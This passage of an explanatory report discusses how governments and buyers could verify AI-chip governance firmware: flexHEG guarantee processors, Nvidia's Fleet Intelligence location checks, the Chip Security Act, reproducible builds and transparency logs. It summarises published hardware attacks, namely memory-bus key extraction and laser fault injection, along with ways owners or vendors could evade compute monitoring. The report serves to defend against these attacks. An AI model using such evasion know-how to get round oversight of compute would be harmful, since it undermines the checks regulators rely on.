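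Large customers can make review compulsory. IOActive reports that, since October 2025, Microsoft has required a S.A.F.E. audit at least every 12 months for most third-party firmware it signs to run at startup. A government that buys many accelerators could require a similar audit and access to the full report. IOActive is also approved to audit companies that use the Caliptra trademark, so buyers can ask someone other than the four founders whether a chip contains the published design.

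### When the owner attacks the chip

These reviews aim to remove flaws, but a government that relies on attestation also has to worry about an owner extracting the signing key. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used an attack called *TEE.fail* to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems that are meant to keep data private even from whoever controls the machine.

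*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that combines control of the operating system with a small, cheap device placed between a memory module and its slot. The processors encrypt data written to memory, but identical data can produce identical encrypted data, and SC Media reports that the researchers used this regularity to obtain attestation keys. Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs depends on the same protected systems, so the attack also broke GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media says neither planned to issue a fix.

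These were commercial processors whose full designs are not public. Secrecy did not protect their keys, and publishing the designs would not have either. Inspecting an open design can show that a key never leaves the chip in normal use, but someone who holds the chip can still spend months measuring it, heating it or shining a laser at it. This particular attack does not apply to Caliptra, which handles its keys inside the chip rather than in outside memory, but the power measurements on Adams Bridge show that an open circuit can also leak information.

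Good design can limit the damage from a successful attack. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports a test of another security chip with public RTL and firmware. The testers used a laser to bypass the chip's signature check and ran their own firmware, but the hardware that stored its secrets still protected them. On an accelerator, that might not be enough for a government that wanted accurate location reports, because altered firmware could perhaps make the chip sign a false report without reading the key.

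## Design studies and deployed tools: open governance firmware for AI chips

Caliptra and OpenTitan are designed to protect firmware in general, and neither includes a program that reports to a government. The most detailed public plan for an open program of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple had the original idea and co-wrote *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which expands it. The report is the first of three commissioned by the British research funder ARIA. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which data centres already use, is a much simpler tool.

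### A processor that checks and an enclosure that protects it

A flexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It checks a claim on the device and signs only the result, such as a statement that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. The enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect that someone is trying to open it, the device erases its secrets, including its signing key, and could also destroy the accelerator.

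Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an inspector whom rival states would all trust, so they want the device to do the inspector's work.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how one of the checks counts the operations that went into a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed, which avoids counting operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. A log with a million entries would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that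 accelerators normally exchange.

A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and feeding it back in as if it were new outside data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had vouched for it or it had existed for some months.

A flexHEG could verify such claims and let the owner decide whether to share them, or it could enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. An enforcing device might also require a firmware update every three months and stop the accelerator if none arrived. A buyer who feared a kill switch would have good reason to object to this.

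Dalrymple's original idea guarded against abuse by having the first set of rules limit all later ones, so that nobody could use an update to add, say, a duty to report the chip's location. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions, because someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a program to recognise them, and then put that program into firmware that nobody could ever correct. They conclude that a device that only verifies, and that nobody can force to update, is probably the best way to achieve the same aim.

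### Why the authors want it fully open

A guarantee processor sees everything that enters or leaves the accelerator, so a compromised one would be well suited to spying. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to rule out two kinds of hidden function. One would let somebody secretly monitor or control the accelerator, which is the buyer's main fear. The other is a deliberate weakness that would let the country that built the device evade rules it had agreed to. Clipper's critics worried mainly about the first kind, but both matter equally in a treaty between rivals.

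They prefer a separate guarantee processor partly because its design is easier to publish. The processor can be small and simple, and a vendor can release its design without revealing how the accelerator works. Inspectors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips.

The enclosure is harder to open to scrutiny because makers of tamper-resistant enclosures commonly rely on secrecy. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. The companies that sell them, IBM and Private Machines, have published little about how the protection works. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available.

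A physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from tiny differences between manufactured objects, would suit an open design better. An enclosure could have a conductive mesh in its walls, and the device could compute its key from the mesh's electrical properties. The design could be public, much as Kerckhoffs wanted for ciphers, because each enclosure would have its own key. Drilling through the wall would destroy the key. However, computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and an attacker might be able to read the key from the circuits while the device is using it.

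Publishing a design may not be enough to satisfy a suspicious government. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite Dual EC as a reason to worry about subtle flaws reviewers cannot easily find in a finished design. They want the designers to justify every choice to experts from the other side, and they expect that some states would accept only a new design they had helped create.

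States that could not work together even on that might use two guarantee processors. Each bloc would build one to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching one in the other. The security hardware might add 10 percent to the cost of an accelerator instead of 5 percent. One rigged processor could also stop the buyer's accelerator by giving a false output. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a similar risk of sabotage in using processors from several manufacturers.

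### From a firmware change to an interlock

The quickest way to add guarantees is with software that uses the attestation features of existing chips. This software could produce a signed record of a training run, but the owner could run other software that keeps no record.

A firmware update would be harder to avoid, because secure boot would stop the owner from replacing it. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU. One of them, the GPU System Processor, can access everything in the GPU, so it could in principle run governance firmware without any new hardware. This would be convenient for a government but not for a buyer. Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

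For stronger guarantees, they favour an interlock, a guarantee processor placed on the only route by which data can reach or leave the accelerator. An owner might feed false readings to a device that only monitors the accelerator from the side. An interlock is harder to deceive because everything the accelerator receives must pass through it. The interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so the vendor does not have to reveal much about it.

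An interlock has to keep up with the data passing through it. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 percent of the H100's computing power, compared with about 3 percent for the links between GPUs and about 0.5 percent for the connection to the wider network.

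They therefore suggest starting with the network card. Many network cards already encrypt data at high speed, and a data centre can replace a card without changing the accelerator. Amazon already uses its own network cards to keep customers separate. However, the card handles only traffic between servers, and GPUs with direct links to one another can exchange data without using it. The card could read the accelerator's memory to find out what the accelerator was doing, but a skilled attacker might be able to falsify what the card read.

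Petrie and Aarne propose the interlock mainly as a check on the owner, but it could also help the owner check the vendor. If closed firmware inside the accelerator tried to send a secret report, it would have to go through the interlock, whose design the owner could read. The interlock could block the report or encrypt it so that only recipients approved by the owner could read it. A buyer might therefore be safer with an open interlock and a closed accelerator than with a closed accelerator alone.

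### Cost, time and the state of the prototype

Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a working version, developed by a third party, at between $10 million and $100 million. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows evidence of tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of what the accelerators computed | about 24 |
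| Automatic checks of that record | 4–14 or more |

The total is between 42 and 92 person-years, or more if the automatic checks prove difficult. The largest uncertainty is in the guarantee processor, which would be the open-source part. The team could start from OpenTitan or a similar design.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The authors wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. In April 2025 they estimated that deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to fit to existing hardware. If vendors had to build the parts into new accelerators, it might take 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. That includes one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. These are rough estimates by people who want the project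 to go ahead, so delays seem more likely than an early finish.

Petrie and Aarne mention only one prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside. Such readings are difficult to fake without changing the hardware, and they may reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. But unlike an interlock, a power meter does not control the data path. It also cannot show where the chip is. It is unclear whether anyone had built a complete flexHEG by late 2026.

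### What Nvidia has deployed

Only part of Fleet Intelligence is open. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news report, describes the software agent that customers install on their servers as open source. The agent sends its data to Nvidia's cloud service. Even if Nvidia published that service's code, customers would have no direct way to see what was running on Nvidia's machines.

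The firmware inside the GPUs is also closed. Petrie and colleagues gave Nvidia's GPU System Processor as an example of a module that companies should be encouraged to make open source, which implies that it was still closed in April 2025.

The agent has read-only access, so it can collect data from a GPU but cannot change its settings or switch it off. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia has described its software as monitoring the health, integrity and inventory of hardware. The software can estimate a GPU's location from the GPU's data and from network delays. A customer can read the agent's source to confirm what it collects, and can uninstall it. Nvidia can insist on the agent because of its contracts and its control of supply, whereas a flexHEG that enforced rules would rely on the hardware.

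TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation makes it safer for Nvidia to publish the agent's code, because the customer controls the server and a dishonest operator could study the code and write an imitation that sends invented data. On a Blackwell system, the imitation would also need a valid signature from a genuine GPU. On a Hopper system, Fleet Intelligence has no such signature to check, so Nvidia would presumably have to rely on inconsistencies in the data or on a site visit.

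Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 as an optional aid to managing data centres. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report, describes an intermediate step in November 2026, when cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Outside that scheme the tool was still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

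Nvidia then announced the requirement for all neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November, a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about the company's export controls (The Business Times, *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*). Nvidia says in its press release that customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls (quoted in Business Standard, *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

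TecnoAndroid found that Nvidia gave no start date and did not describe how auditors would verify a location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia did not disclose an enforcement procedure or penalties, though it plans physical inspections after delivery.

Knowing a GPU's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. As TecnoAndroid points out, a company in a restricted country can rent a GPU in a permitted one over the internet. A guarantee processor could in principle check the GPU's workload, but Fleet Intelligence does not claim to do so.

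### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It lists periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as one example. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including location checks based on network delay.

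Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require such a mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the date of enactment. The feasibility requirement favours existing tools. Fleet Intelligence might qualify as a software mechanism, but a flexHEG that still needed years of development probably would not.

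None of the passages Rehman quotes requires a vendor to publish its mechanism or let an independent expert examine the code. The audits they mention are visits to check whether the chips are still there. A closed program in the GPU's firmware would fit the definition as well as an open one. Other clauses may deal with openness, and the final text could differ.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the bill in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to put it in the final version, which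 Congress had not yet released. The sources said the bill had undergone minimal changes, and Eastland describes it as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

### A location check, step by step

Suppose that the data centre with several thousand accelerators is in Kuala Lumpur, and that a trusted server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, checks where they are. Such a server is called a landmark. One check has four steps:

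1. The landmark sends an accelerator a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The accelerator signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, after 10 milliseconds, and verifies the signature.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance the message could have travelled in that time.

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message had to go out and come back, so it had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction:

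5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The accelerator is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the accelerator needs time to sign. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler could use radio links, which are faster than fibre, so the safer limit is 1,500 kilometres, which assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light. Hainan is still outside that limit.

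A slow reply shows much less. A 30-millisecond reply would put the limit at 3,000 kilometres, far enough to include Hainan, but a busy network in Kuala Lumpur could cause the same delay. The landmark should therefore repeat the check and keep the fastest reply.

Petrie and colleagues explain how a flexHEG could reveal less about its location. If a reply to a landmark took 4 milliseconds without added delay, it would place the accelerator within 400 kilometres of the landmark. The guarantee processor could wait another 6 milliseconds before replying, so that the reply showed only that the accelerator was within 1,000 kilometres. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could measure the delay itself and report only that the accelerator was in a permitted area.

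The calculation is simple enough for the data centre's operator to repeat, but other parts of the check are harder to confirm. The table compares a tool built like Fleet Intelligence, on a GPU that supports attestation, with an open guarantee processor. Nvidia's actual method may differ.

| Part of the check | Tool like Fleet Intelligence | Open guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| Program that handles the request and the reply | Buyer can read it | Buyer can read it |
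| Signing inside the hardware | On trust, because the firmware is closed | Buyer can read the design and firmware, but not confirm that this chip matches them |
| Proof that the key belongs to a genuine chip | On trust, from the vendor's records | On trust, from the records of whoever supervises manufacture |
| Landmark's position and clock | On trust | On trust, unless both sides run landmarks |
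| Calculation of the distance | Buyer can repeat it | Buyer can repeat it |
| What happens to the result afterwards | On trust | On trust |

The American government also has to trust some of these parts. Both versions fail if someone extracts an accelerator's signing key. The flexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent that extraction.

With an open agent, the operator in Kuala Lumpur can read how often the agent sends reports and what they contain. The operator can also monitor the data centre's network for messages that the agent did not send. Monitoring would probably expose a GPU that regularly contacted an unknown server, but not information hidden inside a permitted report.

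## Measurements and deployments: whether shipped firmware matches published source

The operator in Kuala Lumpur can rely on published source only if the firmware in its accelerators came from that source. To check this, the operator needs a reproducible build, meaning that compiling the source again gives an identical file.

*Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird* (Lebon, 2026) explains the benefit of reproducible builds using container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A supplier could put malware in an image and attach a harmless-looking list of contents. A user who can rebuild the image and get an identical file doesn't have to trust the list.

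### Why the same source produces different files

Suppose the vendor compiles its firmware at 10:00 and the operator compiles it at 10:01. If the build writes the time into the file, the two files behave identically but have different hashes. Details of the builder's machine can also get into the file.

| What differs | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The build writes in the current date or time | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
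| File order | The build packs files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files by name first |
| Paths | Debugging data includes the name of the builder's folder | Build in a standard folder, or replace its name with a placeholder |
| Compiler version | A newer compiler chooses different instructions | Record the exact version and use it again |
| Machine details | The build copies in the number of processor cores or the operating system version | Hide these details from the build |
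| Build ID | A tool gives each build an arbitrary label | Calculate the label from the contents |
| Signature | The vendor adds it with a private key | Leave it out of the comparison |

Many tools can take a fixed date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of reading the clock. Compiler versions are harder to deal with, because an operator may need the vendor's exact version years later. Debian, a free operating system, records the build environment for each package in a .buildinfo file. The design of these files dates to 2014 (Levsen 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

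Using the vendor's compiler also means that a match cannot rule out a backdoor like Thompson's.

### Rebuilding 700,000 packages

Many people in the software industry have regarded reproducible builds as impractical for large collections of software. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tested this in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* by running 709,816 package builds with Nix, which builds each package in isolation, using exactly specified inputs. The builds took 14,296 hours and covered 17 snapshots of the Nix collection from July 2017 to April 2023. The researchers compared each result, bit for bit, with the file that the Nix project had distributed at the time.

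In every snapshot, more than 99 percent of the packages compiled again. The share that matched exactly rose from 69 percent to about 91 percent, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020. The drop happened because an update to pip, a standard tool for installing Python packages, changed how it compiled their code. The reproducible share of Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points to 6 percent, then recovered to 98 percent by April 2023. A vendor's firmware could likewise stop being reproducible because someone else changed a tool the vendor uses.

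Malka and colleagues also looked for causes of the mismatches. They found dates in 14.8 percent of the packages they examined, environment settings in 2.2 percent, build IDs in 2.2 percent and operating system details in 1.3 percent. Together these explained only 19.7 percent of cases. Most of the other mismatches were presumably harmless, but a difference caused by an odd tool looks the same as one caused by a backdoor until somebody investigates. A vendor that wants its builds to serve as evidence therefore has to remove harmless differences too.

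Regular testing seems to help keep packages reproducible. The Nix project monitors the packages in its smallest installation image, and over 95 percent of them have been reproducible since May 2019. Elsewhere, packages often became reproducible by accident. Malka and colleagues examined 100 fixes and found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of them.

The researchers downloaded each package's compiler and other build inputs ready-made from the Nix project's own store. They tested whether the package could be reproduced from those inputs, but not whether the inputs were trustworthy, which is an important limitation for anyone worried about a dishonest supplier.

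Debian has two testing services that work very differently (Debian, 2026). One builds each package twice under varied conditions and compares the results, which shows whether the source can build reproducibly. The other monitors the official archive and tries to reproduce the files that Debian ships (Reproducible Builds, 2026). A firmware buyer needs the second kind of test, because two matching builds on a test machine don't show whether the firmware the vendor signed matches the source.

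The service that builds everything twice has the longer published record. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 36,485 packages (95.4 percent) as reproducible in Debian's next version for ordinary 64-bit PCs. Another 1,256 (3.3 percent) compiled, but their two builds did not match. The share of reproducible packages had fallen from 96.3 percent in October 2025, although their number had risen slightly.

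Debian's release team made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Its software now keeps a new package out of the next release if the package can't be reproduced from source, and holds back updates to packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are. Maintainers can ask for an exception but have to explain why they can't fix the problem.

These figures are for ordinary software, not for firmware that runs inside a chip, but they make it harder for a vendor to argue that reproducible firmware is technically infeasible. Debian handles about 38,000 packages from many authors, while an accelerator vendor controls the source and tools for a single product.

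### A firmware check, step by step

Suppose the vendor has published the source of version 5 of its accelerator firmware. The operator can check it in five steps:

1. Download the source and the list of exact build tools.
2. Compile the source with those tools.
3. Remove the vendor's signature from the official file.
4. Hash the two files and compare the results.
5. Ask an accelerator for a signed attestation report and compare its measurement with the value expected for this file.

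The first four steps connect the source to the vendor's file, and the fifth connects the file to a chip. The work is modest for a small device. BitBox, which makes devices that store bitcoin keys, tells its customers that compiling the firmware takes a few minutes. They then compare the SHA-256 hash of the firmware they compiled with that of the published file.

Removing signatures before comparing packages can produce a false mismatch. Unredacted's *feat(repro): content-addressed .deb hashing; per-package verdict* (2026) describes a checking script that could not succeed for any release, for four separate reasons. One was that the script removed the signatures from both sets of packages and then recompressed the packages with the local computer's settings, so a user with a different version of Linux got a different hash even if the contents were the same.

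If the vendor supplies its signature separately, the operator can avoid this problem by checking the signature directly against the rebuilt file.

If the hashes differ, the operator has to find out why. Dasharo, which publishes open-source boot firmware, gives an example in its instructions for a laptop. The rebuilt image and the official one have different hashes, and Dasharo tells users to compare the images with another tool before concluding that the official one contains anything malicious. A difference confined to the signature would be harmless, but the vendor would need to explain a difference in the program code.

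Firmware is harder to compare with an attestation report when the report's measurement covers more than the firmware. VPSBG, a hosting company, says the measurement of its virtual machines also depends on the operating system image, the start-up options and the number of virtual processors, so two machines with the same firmware but different numbers of processors have different measurements. A vendor therefore has to publish how the measurement is calculated as well as the source code.

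Caliptra makes it easier to check shipped firmware against published source. In the layout CHIPS Alliance specifies for version 2.1, the keys and signatures are in a manifest, separate from the program code. The manifest's table contains a hash of each part of the firmware, so an operator can compile the parts and compare their hashes with the table without first removing a signature from the code.

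### Which processor firmware outsiders can rebuild

Intel has gone furthest among the large processor makers. In its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a program called the TDX module isolates a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company's software. Intel's *tdx-module* provides the module's source, signed binaries and instructions for building a file identical to the official one. Intel also publishes the source of the program that loads the module, with instructions for a reproducible build.

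Governance firmware could work much the same way, with the vendor controlling what runs and outsiders able to check it. But the TDX module depends on lower layers that outsiders cannot rebuild. Google (2023) reviewed TDX before its release and noted that Intel's published source omits low-level code such as microcode, the instructions inside the processor that control how it carries out some operations.

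Rebuilding can also help an organisation decide whether to distribute a binary it cannot sign itself. Fedora, a Linux distribution that normally builds everything from source, considered an exception for some Intel-signed programs that run in a protected area of the processor. Under one option, the maintainer would rebuild each new release before accepting it, to prove it came from the published source. The rebuild would use Nix tools instead of Fedora's own, so Fedora would rely on someone else's compilers.

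AMD's published firmware is much less useful for this purpose. It supports Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's counterpart to TDX. AMD says the source is version 1.55.25 of the firmware for one generation of server processors, but as of May 2024 it had published no releases alongside the source. AMD presents the licence as a step towards transparency. The licence lets people assess the code and modify it for use on AMD hardware, but AMD accepts no contributions.

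A commenter in the discussion *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* says the source lacks some files and the build scripts, and that nobody could run a modified version without AMD's signature. This is weak evidence, and AMD may have added material since. If the comment is still accurate, researchers can look for bugs in the source but cannot show that a server runs firmware built from it.

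Outsiders have a better starting point with Caliptra and OpenTitan because their code is public. For Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance also provides firmware build tools and a list of compatible versions. But as of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent rebuild that matches the firmware in a shipped product containing either design. If a vendor adds closed code to the reference firmware, a complete match is impossible.

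The read-only boot code is harder to check, because an operator who rebuilds it might have only the chip's own hash to compare it with.

Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* tests coreboot, open-source firmware that starts ordinary computers, by building each image twice and comparing the results. The test uses the same compiler both times and leaves out the program that coreboot starts next. It shows that boot firmware can be built reproducibly, but it doesn't show that any computer on sale contains a matching copy.

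### How a transparency log works

A successful rebuild shows that one file matches one set of source code, but not whether the vendor has also signed other files. A transparency log deals with this by giving everyone the same list of releases.

The web already depends on such logs. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and public logs of their certificates let a website's owner notice a false one. IETF specifies these logs in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) and points out that they make false certificates detectable but don't prevent them, and that the same mechanism could record any kind of binary data.

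A log stores its entries in a hash tree. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until only one hash is left. This last hash is called the root. The toy hash from the Caliptra example, which multiplies the joined numbers by 37 and takes the remainder after dividing by 97, shows how this works. Suppose a log contains four firmware releases whose hashes are 12, 52, 30 and 71:

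- 12 and 52 make 1252, and 1252 × 37 = 46,324, which leaves 55.
- 30 and 71 make 3071, and 3071 × 37 = 113,627, which leaves 40.
- 55 and 40 make 5540, and 5540 × 37 = 204,980, which leaves 19.

The root is 19. The log's operator signs it together with the number of entries, and publishes this signed statement as a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular release is in the log. For the release with hash 30, the log supplies two numbers, 71 and 55. The data centre joins 30 and 71 and gets 40, then joins 55 and 40 and gets 19, which matches the root. It doesn't need to see any of the other releases.

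Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 2^20 entries, or 1,048,576, needs 20 hashes. With real hashes of 32 bytes each, the proof takes up

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The hashes of all the entries would take about 34 megabytes. For a billion entries, the proof would grow to only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one. Suppose the vendor adds two releases with hashes 08 and 65, which combine to give 92. Joining the old root, 19, with 92 gives a new root of 81. The data centre saved 19 on its last visit, so it needs only 92 from the log to confirm 81. If the log's operator had secretly changed the second release's hash from 52 to 53, the first four entries would give 52 instead of 19, and the proof would fail. Proofs for logs of other sizes may need several hashes.

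The date a release first appeared can also matter. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to its log software, describes a setting that rejects an item that has already been logged. With this setting on, a vendor could not log an old release again to give it a new date.

### Two logs for two customers

These proofs don't prevent a dishonest log operator from keeping two logs, one for the data centre in Kuala Lumpur and one for everybody else. Only the data centre's log would contain a special firmware release. Each log could grow only by appending entries and provide valid proofs, so neither set of readers would notice the difference unless they compared their checkpoints. Engineers call this a split view. Apple forbids split views in the certificate logs that its devices trust, but the rule alone doesn't reveal when a log breaks it.

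Independent witnesses make a split view much harder to create. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it saw and signs a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two. Suppose the data centre accepts a checkpoint only if at least four of five known witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would never do that, so the log's operator would have to corrupt three witnesses. If the data centre required only three signatures, the operator would have to corrupt only one.

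A witness's task is simple because it checks short proofs without having to examine firmware. The American government, the host country's government and a university in a third country could each run one. They wouldn't need to trust one another, or even agree on whether the firmware was acceptable.

Someone else has to monitor the log by downloading every entry and looking for releases that should not be there. The vendor might look for firmware signed with a stolen key, while a foreign government might look for a release whose source it never received. If nobody monitors the log, a malicious release could be listed there without anyone noticing.

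### Logs already in use

Google and Apple run logs for their own products, while Sigstore and Sigsum are logs that many software publishers can share. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) suggests both to developers who want to build a system like Apple's. In an online thread that todsacerdoti started, a Sigsum developer describes Sigsum as a transparency log with "distributed trust assumptions", which in practice means that it depends on witnesses.

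| Log | What it records | Who monitors it | Whether a device refuses unlogged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | Signatures on software, with the signer's key or identity | Publishers and anyone else who wants to | Only if the user's software requires proof of logging |
| Sigsum | Signed hashes of files | Publishers, with witnesses to guard against split views | Only if the user's software requires proof of logging |
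| Pixel | A hash of each operating system release for Google's phones | Anyone who runs the checks | No, the owner checks separately |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all software on the servers | Outside researchers, with tools from Apple | Yes, the user's device won't send data to a server running it |

The Pixel log leaves checking to the owner. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, the phone can return a hash that represents its operating system, and the owner can use an inclusion proof to check that this hash is in the log. Few owners are likely to do this. A few careful owners can still protect the rest if everyone receives the same software, but not if Google sends a special version to one person who never checks.

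*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports a study in which greater transparency made participants more comfortable sharing personal data, though some misunderstood what transparency meant. Automatic checks are safer because they don't depend on what users understand.

### How Apple makes its log count

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple's AI features when a task is too large for a phone. The server has to decrypt the user's request to process it, so Apple needs to convince users that the server won't keep or leak their data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server attests to the software it is running, and the user's device encrypts the request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. A server could still run unlogged software, but it would receive no requests that it could decrypt.

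Apple promises to publish the binary of each release within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore handle data for weeks before outsiders can examine it. An operator of AI accelerators could refuse to install firmware until the vendor had published it.

Besides the binaries, Apple gives researchers tools to verify the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). It also offers rewards of up to $100,000 for a way to run code on the servers without including it in the attestation, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks on users' data.

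Apple has published the source of some important PCC components but not of the whole system. Mortensen contrasts this with a fully open system that has reproducible builds, where reviewers could read the source and confirm that it produced the published binary. For most of PCC, researchers have to work from the binary, which is slower and makes a subtle backdoor harder to find.

The log also depends on Apple for genuine keys. Mortensen points out that the evidence would be worthless if Apple generated the servers' keys insecurely or used keys that somebody else knew, though he doesn't claim that Apple has done either. Apple tries to reduce this risk by photographing components at high resolution during manufacture and inspecting servers again on arrival, with an outside observer. It certifies a server's keys only after these checks.

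In an online discussion of *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a Sigsum developer posting as kfreds welcomed the work but asked Apple to add witness signatures to its log. Without them, researchers could check a consistent log while a selected group of phones received a different one. It is unclear whether Apple has since added witnesses.

Apple makes it hard to target a particular user through its servers. An outside company hides the user's internet address, and the request carries a credential that doesn't identify the user. Apple's equipment could still send some requests to a compromised server, but it couldn't easily select that user's. Governance firmware cannot copy this protection, because a location report has to identify the chip. A vendor that knows which chips are in Kuala Lumpur can easily prepare an update for them alone, so a shared log matters more for governance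 firmware.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to other companies' hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a collaboration with Google and Nvidia to run PCC in Google's data centres. According to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*, the servers have Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says it still controls the PCC software, and it keeps a separate append-only list of the Google hardware in the system.

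This is probably the closest commercial parallel to a public log for AI accelerators, but it was only a preview in mid-2026. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to update its security guide later that year.

### Why the operator needs both

If the accelerator vendor has a log but no published source, the operator can confirm that its chips run the same release as everybody else's. But every customer's copy could contain the same hidden reporting function, and the log would still correctly record the release's hash. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, describe the same weakness in attestation when one supplier provides both the binary and the hash that customers should expect.

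Suppose the source is published and builds are reproducible, but there is no log. Reviewers rebuild version 5, confirm that it matches and find no problem in the source. The vendor then signs a special version for Kuala Lumpur. The operator there will notice the difference if it compares its own chips with the public build, but it may never check if it relies on the reviewers' results. If it does find a mismatch, the vendor could supply altered source and call it an urgent local fix. The firmware would match that source perfectly, though none of the reviewers had seen it.

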